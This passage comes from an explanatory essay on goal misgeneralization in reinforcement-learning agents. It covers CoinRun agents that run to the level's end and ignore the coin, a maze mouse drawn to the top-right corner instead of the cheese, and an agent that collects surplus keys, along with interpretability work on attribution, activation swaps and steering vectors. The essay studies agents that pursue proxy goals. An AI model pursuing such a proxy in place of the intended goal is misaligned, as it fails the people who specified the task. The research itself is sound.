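- The actor gives both the same action probabilities: f(h(o₁)) = f(h(o₂)).

If the shared layers lose the difference between the observations, the actor and critic must both treat them alike, because they receive the same input for each. The reverse doesn't hold, because the shared layers could represent the cheese's position precisely while the actor gave it no weight.

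The 3 by 3 grid shows how differently the actor and critic can group the same states. To follow a shortest route in training, the actor only has to distinguish states where the mouse is in the top row, where it goes right, from the others, where it goes up. So two groups are enough for the eight training states in which the mouse still has to move.

The critic has to distinguish states by the number of moves remaining, from one to four, so it needs four groups. It can merge the top left with the bottom right, since both are two moves from the cheese. An actor following this rule has to separate them, because it goes right from the top left and up from the bottom right. Layers shared by the actor and critic have to separate any two states that either one needs to distinguish, which takes six groups. None of these groupings uses the position of the cheese.

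Garcin, McInroe and colleagues make the same point in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The most compact representation for its actor has just two groups, parts it should accept and parts it should reject. They argue that a single representation generally can't be the most compact one for both the actor and the critic.

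They also trained PPO agents on Procgen games with separate layers for the actor and critic. Compared with shared layers, the actor's layers carried 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, while the critic's carried 35% more. The action the agent had taken between two consecutive images was 23% easier to identify from the actor's layers and 48% harder from the critic's.

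In the coin and cheese agents, the policy and the critic shared layers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can cause interference. If the critic's training signal dominates, the shared layers may become good at predicting value but poor at supporting a better policy. A finding about the shared layers therefore doesn't show which of the two uses the information there.

These possibilities require different evidence. If the shared layers have lost the coin's position, no method should be able to recover it from their output. We can look for a merge in the critic by moving the coin in an image and checking whether the value estimate changes, and for a merge in the actor by checking whether the action probabilities change. But every policy takes the same action in many states, so a merge found only in the actor may do little more than redescribe the behaviour we wanted to explain.

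### What "merged" means for continuous activations

Each layer of a neural network outputs a long list of real numbers, called activations, and two different images almost never produce identical lists. Requiring identical activations is therefore too strict a test of whether a network merges two images.

For the actor and critic, we can allow a small tolerance, as Abel did for states with similar action values. For example, we might call two states merged for the critic if their estimated values differ by less than 0.1 points. Merging is then a matter of degree, and the right tolerance depends on what we want to explain.

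Small differences in the actor's output can add up over many steps. Suppose the agent moves right with probability 0.99 when the coin is ahead and 0.97 when it is behind. The chance of moving right 30 times in a row is then about 74% in the first case and 40% in the second.

The shared layers are harder to judge because the distance between two lists of activations can be misleading. A later layer can amplify a tiny difference until it changes the action, or give a large difference no weight. The rest of the network may therefore still distinguish two states with similar activations.

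In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) looked for groups in the activations of agents trained on four Procgen games, including CoinRun. They added a module that compressed each state's activations into two dimensions while trying to keep similar states close together. The module then assigned each state to the nearest of eight learned centres, and the states that shared a centre formed a cluster. The policy received the cluster's number as an extra input.

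Their clearest example comes from Ninja, a game much like CoinRun in which the agent crosses a level to touch a mushroom at the far right. One cluster contained states in which the agent approached the right edge and touched the mushroom. Zhang and colleagues compared two consecutive images and concluded that whether a state fell in this cluster depended on whether the right-hand wall was in view, not the mushroom. In another episode, the agent paced back and forth on a ledge for a long time with no mushroom visible, and the states stayed in the same cluster.

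We would expect this from an agent that recognized the end of a level by its wall. But two states in the same cluster can have different activations, and the policy receives those activations as well as the cluster number. Zhang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by hand, and a smaller number would have grouped more states together.

The module may also have helped create the groups, because it trained together with the agent and tended to pull states in the same cluster closer together. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the activations of an ordinary PPO agent, they found no clear clusters. The Ninja result is therefore better evidence about what the modified agent responds to than about how an ordinary network groups its states.

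A more direct test used Jumper, where the agent looks for a carrot with the help of a radar that shows the carrot's direction and distance. Erasing the carrot from an image left the state in the same cluster. This grouping may be harmless, because the radar already gives the carrot's position. The edited image also can't occur in the game, where the radar never points to a nearby carrot that doesn't exist. CoinRun is different because the agent can encounter a coin in the middle of a level.

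### A villager in place of a tree trunk

The Minecraft agent VPT shows how a merge can be partial. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied this 250-million-parameter agent in *Interpretability in Action*. It learned first from 70,000 hours of video of people playing the game, then through reinforcement learning on the task of making a diamond pickaxe. It normally begins an episode by going to the nearest tree and chopping it for wood.

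Jucys and colleagues replaced a tree's trunk with a villager in brown clothes, standing under the leaves. Villagers normally run away when attacked, so they used invisible barriers to keep this one in place. Killing a villager takes about 20 punches, and the VPT agent did so in roughly 30% of episodes. They concluded that VPT had mistaken the villager for a tree trunk.

If VPT had fully merged the villager with a tree, its actor would give both the same action probabilities. When it faces a real tree, its probability of attacking is often above 99.99%. Jucys and colleagues blocked every attack with a probability below 99%, and the agent still chopped down a tree but left the villager alone. The actor therefore gave attacking the villager a lower probability, even though it often attacked both. VPT samples an action from these probabilities 20 times a second, so a 90% chance of attacking would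 still produce about 18 attacks a second.

The evidence from the earlier layers is weaker. Jucys and colleagues combined the outputs of many filters in the fifth convolutional layer into a single colour picture, which showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. But they reduced the layer's output to three numbers at each point to make the picture, and this may have removed the difference between the two. They also used attribution, which estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the network's output. When VPT had a choice between a real tree and the villager under leaves, slightly more of the attribution fell on the real tree.

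This is a partial merge in the actor by the definition above, and it remains unclear whether the earlier layers lost anything. Unlike the CoinRun agent, which goes to a place where there may be no object at all, VPT seems to mistake one object for another because of what surrounds it. The leaves may still have a similar role to the end wall, since the attribution fell more on the leaves than on the trunk when VPT was far from a tree.

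### An agent that collects too many keys

In CoinRun and the fixed-corner maze, the proxy matched the intended reward perfectly in training. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze game where the match was imperfect. The agent collects keys, each of which can open one chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests at test.

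At test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half were useless. Langosco and colleagues describe its proxy as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. An agent that only collected keys would have earned nothing in training, so this agent can't have ignored chests the way a place-only mouse ignores cheese.

The agent may have merged two achievements, picking up a key and opening a chest. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines a similar proxy for its own version of the game, one that gives a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η is between 0 and 1. An agent pursuing this proxy would collect keys too early even in training, so the proxy and the intended reward are only approximately indistinguishable on the training levels.

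That mistake lowers the agent's return in training only slightly. With a discount factor of 0.999, a 20-step detour to fetch a key reduces the discounted value of the remaining chests by about 2%. Training therefore only weakly discourages such detours, provided the agent still has time to open the chests.

But the agent has to distinguish keys from chests to use them at all, so it could only merge them in how much it values them. A key has value in training because it makes a future reward possible. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the error as confusing reward with value. In its main example, a reward function mistakenly gives a small reward to a state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. A policy that maximizes this reward can stay in that state and never reach the goal.

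State abstraction suggests another possibility, which Langosco and colleagues don't discuss. The agent may have merged useful keys with surplus ones. Suppose a training level has n keys and 2n chests. After the agent has opened m chests, it holds at most n − m keys, and 2n − m chests remain. The remaining chests always outnumber the keys it holds by at least n, so every key in training can open a chest.

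A grouping that ignores whether any chest is left for the next key would therefore not lower the agent's reward in training. In a test level with three chests and six keys, it would group the three surplus keys with training keys that could each open a chest. The agent would then have a reason to collect all six. This is the same kind of error as in the 3 by 3 grid, where the grouping merges no training states and goes wrong only when applied to new ones.

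The agent's behaviour on the training levels could help decide between these explanations. If it values keys the way it values chests, it should sometimes leave a nearby chest closed to fetch another key, even when opening the chest first would earn more reward. If it has merged useful keys with surplus ones, it should collect keys at the right time in training and waste time only when there are more keys than chests.

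## What the CoinRun network does with the coin and the end wall

Jacob Hilton and colleagues trained a network on ordinary CoinRun, worked out what some of its parts responded to, and published the network along with their tools. jbkjr and Langosco later ran the same network on levels with moved coins. It ignored any coin it didn't bump into and kept moving right to the end of the level, as jbkjr and Langosco's own agent did. Hilton's findings therefore describe a network with the failure we want to explain.

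### How attribution works

Hilton's network has five convolutional layers followed by several fully connected layers. The actor and critic share all their weights except those in the last layer, which outputs nine action scores for the actor and one value estimate for the critic. The value depends mostly on the agent's chance of reaching the coin, so Hilton's team reports it as a percentage.

A convolutional layer computes grids of numbers called channels, each of which responds to one kind of local pattern wherever it occurs in the image. The third layer has 32 channels, and attribution estimates how much each number in them raised or lowered the value estimate.

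The simplest way to attribute the value estimate to individual activations is to multiply each activation by the slope of the value estimate at that point. This can go wrong when an effect levels off. Suppose the value rises by 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 2, the slope is zero, so the attribution is too, even though the activation raised the value by 1.

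Hilton's team used a method called integrated gradients, which averages the slope along the way:

attribution = activation × average slope as all activations rise together from zero to their actual levels

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 gives the correct answer, 1. The attributions for a layer always add up to the difference between the actual value estimate and the estimate with that layer's activations set to zero.

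To get from 32 channels to a few readable features, the team factorized the attributions. They took a few thousand images from play and made a table M with a row for each position in each image and a column for each channel. They then looked for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product comes close to M:

M ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a feature, a weighted combination of channels, and W records how strongly each feature is present at each position. Attributions can be negative, so the team entered the positive and negative parts as separate rows. Most features were close to single channels. To see what a feature detected, the team looked at the image patches that activated it most.

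### A coin feature and a false coin

One feature in the third layer responded strongly to coins, and others responded to buzzsaws and enemies. The team found the other layers much harder to interpret. Coins usually received positive attribution when they came into view, so seeing a coin seemed to raise the critic's estimate.

When the agent was moving right at full speed, the coin feature also responded in the top left of the image, where the original version of CoinRun paints two grey squares to show the agent's speed. The agent is always in the centre of the image and the coin in ordinary levels is always to its right, so no coin appeared in the left half of the image during training.

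In one episode, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. The team traced the jump to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that the network had detected as a coin. The shape happened to be next to a wall. The jump was too brief to affect what the agent did.

With a reward of 10 points, 3 percentage points are worth about 0.3 points. This effect is small, but it bears on where a merge could be. The critic reads the same final layer as the actor, so the signal from the false coin must have survived through the shared layers, which means that in this network they had not lost the coin altogether. But the shape was next to a wall, as real coins were in training, so it is unclear whether the same shape in the middle of a level would have had any effect.

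Hilton's team also checked some features by editing the network. When they removed the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while the rate of other failures hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the share to 32.20%, so the network evidently had other ways to detect them. The team made a similar edit for enemies moving left, but neither edit involved the coin, so we have no similar evidence that the actor used the coin feature. Removing that feature might have changed little on ordinary levels anyway, because an agent that heads right will reach the coin without seeing it.

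### Why ordinary levels can't separate the coin from the wall

Attribution sometimes had the wrong sign. For example, a buzzsaw seemed to raise the value. Hilton's team suspected that this happened because some things in the game nearly always appear together, such as the coin and the long wall at the end of each level. If the value should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall.

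This example extends to the groupings from the 3 by 3 grid. Let c be 1 when a coin is in view and 0 otherwise, and define w the same way for the end wall. All four formulas below add 2% when both are in view, so they fit ordinary levels equally well.

| Change in value (%) | Attribution to coin and wall when both are present | Coin without wall | Wall without coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| c + w | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
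| 3c − w | 3 and −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2w | 0 and 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2cw | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first and last rows have identical attributions on ordinary levels. In the last row, the average slope for the coin is 1, because the wall's activation rises from 0 to 1 along with the coin's. But a moved coin gets half the usual bonus under the first row's formula and none under the last row's.

Positive attribution to the coin on ordinary levels is therefore evidence against a critic that responds only to the wall. It doesn't show whether the critic assigns value to the coin wherever it appears or only in its usual place. A coin could also lose all its attribution when someone moves it, even if the network detects it as well as before.

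### The diversity hypothesis

The team found readable features only in networks trained on many different levels. They therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis: a network tends to develop readable features for an aspect of a game, such as its objects, if and only if the training levels vary enough in that aspect. CoinRun varies where objects are, and the readable features detected objects.

To test this, the team trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two networks for each number of levels. On average, two researchers rated about 20% of a network's features as interpretable with 100 training levels and 84% with 100,000. Over the same range, the share of new levels that the agents completed rose from about 63% to over 99%.

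The ratings were subjective, and the researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on. They called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

If it is right, we would expect a network trained on ordinary CoinRun to have features that pick out coins next to the end wall, but we would have no reason to expect one that picks out coins anywhere. Ordinary CoinRun varies almost everything about a level except the coin's place next to that wall.

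### What changed when the coin moved

jbkjr and Langosco applied Hilton's tools to levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. They also repeated the factorization on images from these levels. On ordinary levels, one feature had clearly stood for coins. Now several features included many coins, but mixed with other things, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none of them seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings.

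The researchers called these results "somewhat inconclusive", since the network was clearly sensitive to the coin in some way. Tracking the network's value estimate throughout one episode gave them a clearer picture. The estimate may have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall at the far right.

At face value, the loss of attribution suggests a critic like the one in the last row of the table, which credits the coin only when it is next to the wall. Hilton agreed in a comment on the post that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he raised several problems with the analysis of the network.

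The network was trained on the original CoinRun, but the levels with moved coins came from the Procgen version, which has no grey speed squares. The network has no memory and sees one image at a time, so it needed those squares to tell how fast the agent was moving. Without them, every image was unfamiliar, wherever the coin was, and this may have caused some of the change in the features.

Hilton also pointed out that jbkjr and Langosco had used the altered levels both to choose the features and to compute the attributions. Factorization tends to pick out features that receive a lot of attribution, so if moving the coin weakened the attribution to the coin feature, the method could have left that feature out even though the feature was still active in the network. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their attribution on the altered ones.

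The image patches that illustrate a feature can also mislead, because they show only its strongest examples. A feature that gives coins a little weight may have coins in most of its patches, so the mixed features may respond less to coins than their patches suggest.

Attribution is an activation multiplied by an average slope, so it falls if either one falls. When the coin is moved, the coin feature may respond less, which would mean that the early layers detect the coin less well, or it may respond as before while the later layers give it less weight. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture of both. The difference matters for where a merge could be, because only weaker detection would suggest that the shared layers are losing information about the coin.

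The later layers may play a part. A convolutional layer applies the same detector across the whole image, so a coin behind the agent should activate the coin channel much as a coin ahead does. The fully connected layers that follow have separate weights for each position. No coin appeared on the left in training, so those layers were never trained on the value of a coin there.

Langosco and colleagues later made a different kind of attribution map for their own agent, using the gradient of the value estimate with respect to each pixel. In both training and test levels, the end wall received a lot of attribution, and the coin, enemies and buzzsaws occasionally received some. They found the signs of the attributions hard to interpret and looked only at their size. They concluded only that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin, which might still matter somewhat.

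That restraint is justified. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers use saliency maps to explain game-playing agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. It recommends using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by changing the game.

### Testing the critic with and without a coin

Langosco and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the critic, comparing its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were high at the end of the level, and the coin had no discernible effect on them.

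The critic's estimate stayed high when the agent was at the end wall with no coin in view. If the estimate depended on seeing the coin there, it should have been much lower than usual, perhaps by several points out of 10, because the reward that normally comes next was missing. Since the expected drop is so large, its absence counts heavily against the both-together grouping, in which only a coin in its usual place is a success, and against the idea that the critic had learned the intended goal.

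The test gives weaker evidence against the either-or grouping, which treats the coin and the end of the level as equally good. A critic using this grouping should give a higher estimate when a coin is close by in the middle of a level. But a skilled agent nearly always finishes, so its estimates there are already high. Discounting takes only about a point off a reward 100 steps away, so a nearby coin could raise the estimate by only about that much, and by less if the end was near. Differences in hazards between images could hide part of this increase.

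The false coin in Hilton's network raised the value by only 0.3 points, which would be easy to miss. So the two findings wouldn't necessarily conflict even if they came from the same network.

The place-only grouping describes this critic best. But the critic has to recognize the place from a picture, and the most obvious sign of it is the end wall. Because the critic has seen tall walls facing left only, or almost only, at the end of a level, it treats "near the end of the level" and "near a tall wall facing left" as the same thing.

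### A wall the agent can pass through

To test whether the actor was also heading for the wall, Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the agent could pass through it. The critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, so an agent that acted on those values would have stopped there. The actual agent went through the wall in all 114 trials, which makes it unlikely that its true rate of stopping is above about 3%.

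Langosco and colleagues concluded that the critic had learned the proxy "reach the end of the level," while the actor had learned "move right."

This is possible because the actor doesn't use the critic's output to choose an action. The two proxies never conflicted during training. Moving right brought the agent closer to the end of the level at almost every step, so training with the critic's estimates reinforced that action. The level ended as soon as the agent touched the coin, so the actor never had to learn to stop. No training level had anything beyond the wall, so neither output was trained for that region.

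The two outputs also need different information. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that the features an agent needs to act well across a family of levels are not enough to predict value accurately. In its comparison of six PPO agents trained on between 200 and 10,000 Procgen levels, those trained on more levels made larger errors in their value estimates but did better on new levels.

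In CoinRun, the critic has to estimate how far away the reward is and what dangers remain, so a view of the end wall is very useful to it. The actor doesn't need that view, because it only has to respond to the gap or enemy in front of it and otherwise keep going right.

An actor like this merges even more states than the place-only grouping does, because it ignores both where the coin is and how far along the level the agent is. On the training levels this is safe by the loosest of the four tests for merging states, which requires only that merged states share a best action. But the claim that the agent treats reaching the coin and reaching the end as the same achievement assumes that it recognizes some achievement. The critic seems to, since its estimates peak near the wall, though the actor could behave as it does without recognizing any.

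The result rules out an actor that treats the wall as a destination, but it doesn't prove that the actor has no information about its place in the level. The coin was next to the wall in training, so pressing right was the correct action there too. An actor that recognized the last stretch of the level and had learned to press right in it would also go through the wall.

### Does the coin still attract the agent a little?

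The agent trained by Langosco and colleagues missed the coin somewhat less often than their baseline, an agent that can't see the coin and touches it only by accident. This suggests that seeing the coin makes the agent somewhat more likely to take it. If the actor only moves right, the coin should make no difference to it, and the place-only grouping doesn't predict this effect either.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, offer a reason to be cautious. They trained a new agent with the same number of levels and steps, then tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple baseline that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right got the coin 55.50% of the time.

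The trained agent therefore did only 3.63 percentage points better than a rule that ignores the image. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference may just reflect the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. An agent that dies early in a level never gets to the coins further along, so a more skilled agent will run into more coins even if it isn't trying to reach them.

It isn't clear that this explains the earlier result. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores are quite different from those of Langosco and colleagues, and that one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed that the baselines differed. If the earlier baseline came from an equally skilled agent, hazards would affect the agent and the baseline equally, and the gap would have to come from the coin. The newer results do show that a gap can be attributed to the coin only if the baseline matches the agent in everything except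 whether it can see the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues also watched individual episodes. In one, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in plain view behind it. This is where we would least expect the agent to respond to a coin, because in training the coin was never on its left. Another episode is more informative because the coin lay ahead of the agent, near some enemies. The agent hung back, although touching the coin would have ended the level before the enemies could reach it. It seemed to treat the enemies as obstacles on the way right, and the coin made no apparent difference to its behavior.

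The either-or grouping fits these episodes poorly, because an agent using it should take a coin that is visible and within reach. At most, the coin weakly influences an actor that mainly moves right.

### Whether the coin reaches the last layers

None of this shows whether the network's later layers still contain the position of a moved coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues came closest to testing this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained a PPO agent on levels with the coin at the end and tested it on levels with the coin moved, but let it ask for help. When it did, a second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, chose the action.

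In their first version, the agent asked for help when its action probabilities showed that it was uncertain. It rarely asked when it came across a coin in the middle of a level. It asked most often at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may have realized there that the coin was missing. A simpler possibility is that the agent was uncertain because it had hardly any experience of standing at the wall with the level still running, since touching the coin ended the level in training. It could be uncertain for this reason without registering anything about the coin.

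Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, a separate network that learns what normal inputs look like and flags unusual ones. When they gave it the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer, its requests for help didn't correlate with whether a coin appeared in the middle of the level. The layer may have lost the coin, but this result doesn't establish that, because the detector also did poorly on the raw images, which certainly contain the coin. They point out that the coin takes up very few pixels. A detector that misses a small object in the image could also miss a weak signal in the activations.

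The most informative comparison used controllers trained directly on levels with moved coins. Each learned to choose, at every step, between the original agent's action and the helper's. One controller received the raw image, and another received only the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer.

| Input to the controller | Asks for help when the coin is present | Asks for help when the coin is absent |
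|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Agent's activations | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% |

The controller with the raw image learned to ask for help when it saw the coin. The other asked for help mostly near ledges, where the coin often was, and its requests didn't seem to depend on the coin itself. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin.

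This is the best evidence that the shared layers themselves merge states with different coin positions, but the experiment does not establish that they do. Both controllers performed very well, far better than any other way of asking for help. Because asking near ledges worked, using a faint or awkwardly encoded coin signal would have improved the second controller's performance little, even if the layers contained one. A more direct test would train a small classifier to read the coin's position from the activations, with no easier strategy available to it.

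The result also concerns only the second-to-last layer. Earlier layers could still represent the coin, as the third layer of Hilton's network did on ordinary levels. In that network, something that looked like a coin also affected the critic, so its signal must have reached the final shared layer. The two networks may differ, or the later layers may pass on the coin's signal only when the coin is next to a wall, which would fit both results. To find out, someone would have to place the same coin next to the wall and away from it, in otherwise identical images, and follow the signal through the layers of a single network.

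## How the maze network tracks the cheese

Mini and colleagues carried out much of this experiment on the maze agent. They moved the cheese in otherwise identical mazes and looked at how the activations halfway through the n = 5 network changed. They also overwrote some of those activations to see whether the mouse would go somewhere else. Overwriting gives stronger evidence than attribution because it shows directly how the activations affect the agent's actions.

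### When the agent goes for the cheese

In mazes with a decision square, always predicting "reaches the cheese" is right 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues looked for features of a maze that would allow better predictions. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

P(reaches the cheese) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

They fitted the weights on 80% of the runs, tested the predictions on the other 20%, and repeated this with ten different splits. Three distances raised the average accuracy to 82.4%:

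- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square

All three weights were negative, so the agent is less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances is larger.

The effect of the number of steps is expected, because discounting makes a distant reward worth less and a long path offers more chances to go wrong. Mini and colleagues also showed the effect directly by redesigning a maze so that the path to the cheese was longer but the straight-line distances stayed the same. The agent became far less likely to go for the cheese.

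More surprisingly, the straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after the regression accounted for path length. The mouse can't walk through walls, so an agent that maximized discounted reward would have no use for this distance once it knew the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese helps trigger the agent's pursuit of it.

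The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is the least secure of the three. The two distances between these squares tend to be correlated, so their effects are hard to separate, and leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. In the comments on their companion LessWrong post, Mini and colleagues report that it didn't help in some regressions on a second set of 10,000 runs. They also fitted the same model to the networks from n = 3 to n = 15. The weight on straight-line distance was zero for three of those 13 networks and positive for one, while the other two weights were negative for all 13.

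The distance between the cheese and the top-right square is the best predictor of the three. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9%. In one maze from the companion post, the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner. In another, it passes up cheese that is only two squares off its route but farther from the corner. Maze size may explain part of the overall pattern, since only large mazes have room for cheese far from the corner.

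The effect of distance to the cheese fits the either-or grouping. The grouping also predicts more failures when the corner is close, but the evidence for this is mixed. The distance from the decision square to the corner is not a useful predictor on its own. In an early regression with four features, the agent chose the cheese more often when the corner region was far away. Mini and colleagues later dismissed this result as a statistical artifact because the sign of the effect changed depending on which other features they included.

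The either-or grouping also doesn't explain why the distance between cheese and corner matters so much, and if anything it predicts the opposite effect. The mazes have no loops, so the path from the cheese to the corner runs through the decision square. At a fixed distance to the cheese, when the cheese is farther from the corner, the decision square usually is too. An either-or agent should then be more likely to choose the cheese, but the actual agent was less likely to.

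The closer the cheese is to its usual place, the more strongly it seems to attract this agent. That resembles a softened version of the both-together grouping, plus a separate attraction to the top right, although Mini and colleagues prefer to say the agent has several goals that depend on context. Brown and Young gave each object a single fixed score and correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of new pairs. A single score for the cheese would not be enough here, because its pull depends on where it is.

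### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network outputs 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. The game board is 25 by 25 squares, so each position in a channel corresponds to a patch of the maze about 1.6 squares wide. Each convolutional layer passes information only a short distance across the image, so an activation at this depth mostly reflects the nearby part of the maze.

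Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, noticed that channel 55 had positive activations where the cheese was and negative ones elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. By visual inspection, they found 11 channels that follow the cheese this way. Setting all of channel 55 to zero made the agent slightly less inclined to go for the cheese and had no other visible effect.

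A later study of a maze network from the same family, Trim and Grayston's *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), found no such channel near the input. Channels in the first convolutional layer responded to walls, paths and corners, but none responded specifically to the mouse or the cheese. In the next block of layers, several channels responded near the mouse, but still none responded specifically to the cheese. Trim and Grayston suggest that the network may have learned to ignore the cheese, or may identify it only in deeper layers.

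Early layers could represent the cheese through a combination of channels, even without a dedicated cheese channel. Trim and Grayston make a similar point about the input image, where the cheese is easy to see when the red, green and blue channels are combined, but picking it out from the separate channels requires comparing their values. The early layers of the n = 5 network must carry the cheese's position in some form, since channel 55 has no other source for it.

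### Swapping activations between mazes

A channel can follow the cheese without affecting what the agent does, because later layers may give it no weight. It might also carry other information, such as where the walls are. Mini and colleagues tested both possibilities by resampling, which replaces some of a network's activations with those it produces for a different input:

1. Run the network on maze A with the mouse at the decision square, and record the most likely action.
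2. Generate maze B, which has different walls, with the cheese at the same coordinates as in maze A.
3. Run the network on maze B and save the activations of the 11 channels.
4. Run the network on maze A again, but overwrite those 11 channels with the saved activations and leave the other 117 alone.
5. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the most likely action has changed.
6. Repeat the procedure with the cheese somewhere else in maze B.

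If the 11 channels carry only the position of the cheese, swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's choices. Across 200 mazes, this swap changed the most likely action in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the cheese was in a different place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choices mainly through the position of the cheese, though they also seem to carry a little other information.

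We shouldn't expect the second figure to be close to 100%, because the first move toward the new cheese position may be the same as toward the old one, and the agent often heads for the top right wherever the cheese is. When the saved activations came from a maze with the cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead.

A second measurement gave a weaker result. Mini and colleagues compared the agent's action probabilities before and after the swap at every free square in 30 mazes, and did the same for 11 other channels picked at random.

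| Measure | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely action at the decision square changes (11 cheese channels) | 11% | 40% |
| Average change in action probabilities (11 cheese channels) | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Average change in action probabilities (11 random channels) | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Swapping the cheese channels changed the agent's behavior more, on average, when the cheese had moved, while swapping random channels did not, as we would expect. But even with the cheese in the same place, swapping the cheese channels affected the agent more than swapping the random ones. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, thought these results were somewhat weaker than they should be if the channels depended only on the cheese's position.

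The team may have picked channels that have a large effect on behaviour overall, which would raise both figures in the second row. The average also covers every free square, including corridors where the position of the cheese hardly affects the best move. A large change at one decision square can barely affect that average, so the first row better measures whether the channels influence the choice between cheese and corner.

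Swaps like this don't always have an effect, even in agents that reach their goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar test on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model navigating a grid. The experimenters replaced one layer's activations with those from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else and the best action was different. The model's action didn't change in any of the 456 runs. The maze network is unusually easy to influence at a single layer, which makes its result more informative.

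### Steering the mouse with one activation

Mini and colleagues could also send the mouse to places where there was no cheese. They chose a target square and set the activation at the corresponding position in channel 55 to +5.5. The mouse often went to the target and ignored the real cheese, although they had changed only one of the 32,768 activations. They had picked 5.5 by trial and error on a single maze.

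The method works well for targets in the upper right and less reliably elsewhere. To measure this, Mini and colleagues used the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₜ of taking the correct action at each of the t steps on the shortest path to the target:

normalized path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

The score is a geometric mean, so a path doesn't score lower just because it is longer. In 13 by 13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all target squares. Editing all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, raised the average to 0.695.

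Even with these averages, the edit clearly doesn't give full control over where the mouse goes. If the mouse had a 0.647 probability of taking the correct action at every step, it would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1.3% of the time, or about 2.6% with a probability of 0.695. It can still get there after a wrong turn.

Steering gets harder as the target gets farther from the path between the start and the top-right corner. One of the researchers guessed, without measuring it, that steering in the largest mazes would succeed about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. Still, the edit made the mouse more likely to reach its target at every distance from that path. The unedited agent also tends to ignore real cheese that is far from its usual place, so a false cheese signal seems to have much the same limits as real cheese.

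Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they have not identified. Zeroing channel 55 had only a slight effect, so the network doesn't depend on that channel alone.

The comparison between real cheese and the edits is less conclusive about whether the network also tracks the cheese outside the 11 channels. Real cheese produces a whole pattern of activations in each channel, while the edit changes one activation to a value chosen by hand, so the edit might be less effective even if only those 11 channels mattered. Replacing the activations in all 11 with those that real cheese produces at the target, then measuring the same path probabilities, would distinguish the limits of the edit from the influence of other channels.

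### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Another way to steer the agent is to change all 32,768 activations in the layer at once. Let a(o) be the list of activations in this layer for image o. The team ran the network on two images of the same maze, one with cheese and one without, with the mouse on its starting square in both. The difference is the cheese vector:

cheese vector = a(maze with cheese) − a(maze without cheese)

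They then subtracted this list of numbers from the layer's activations at every step of the episode. At the starting square, this gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. The result is less predictable once the mouse has moved, because the activations also depend on where the mouse is.

Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Mini and colleagues checked that this wasn't just the effect of disturbing the network. When they added random numbers of a similar size instead, the agent's behaviour became somewhat incoherent.

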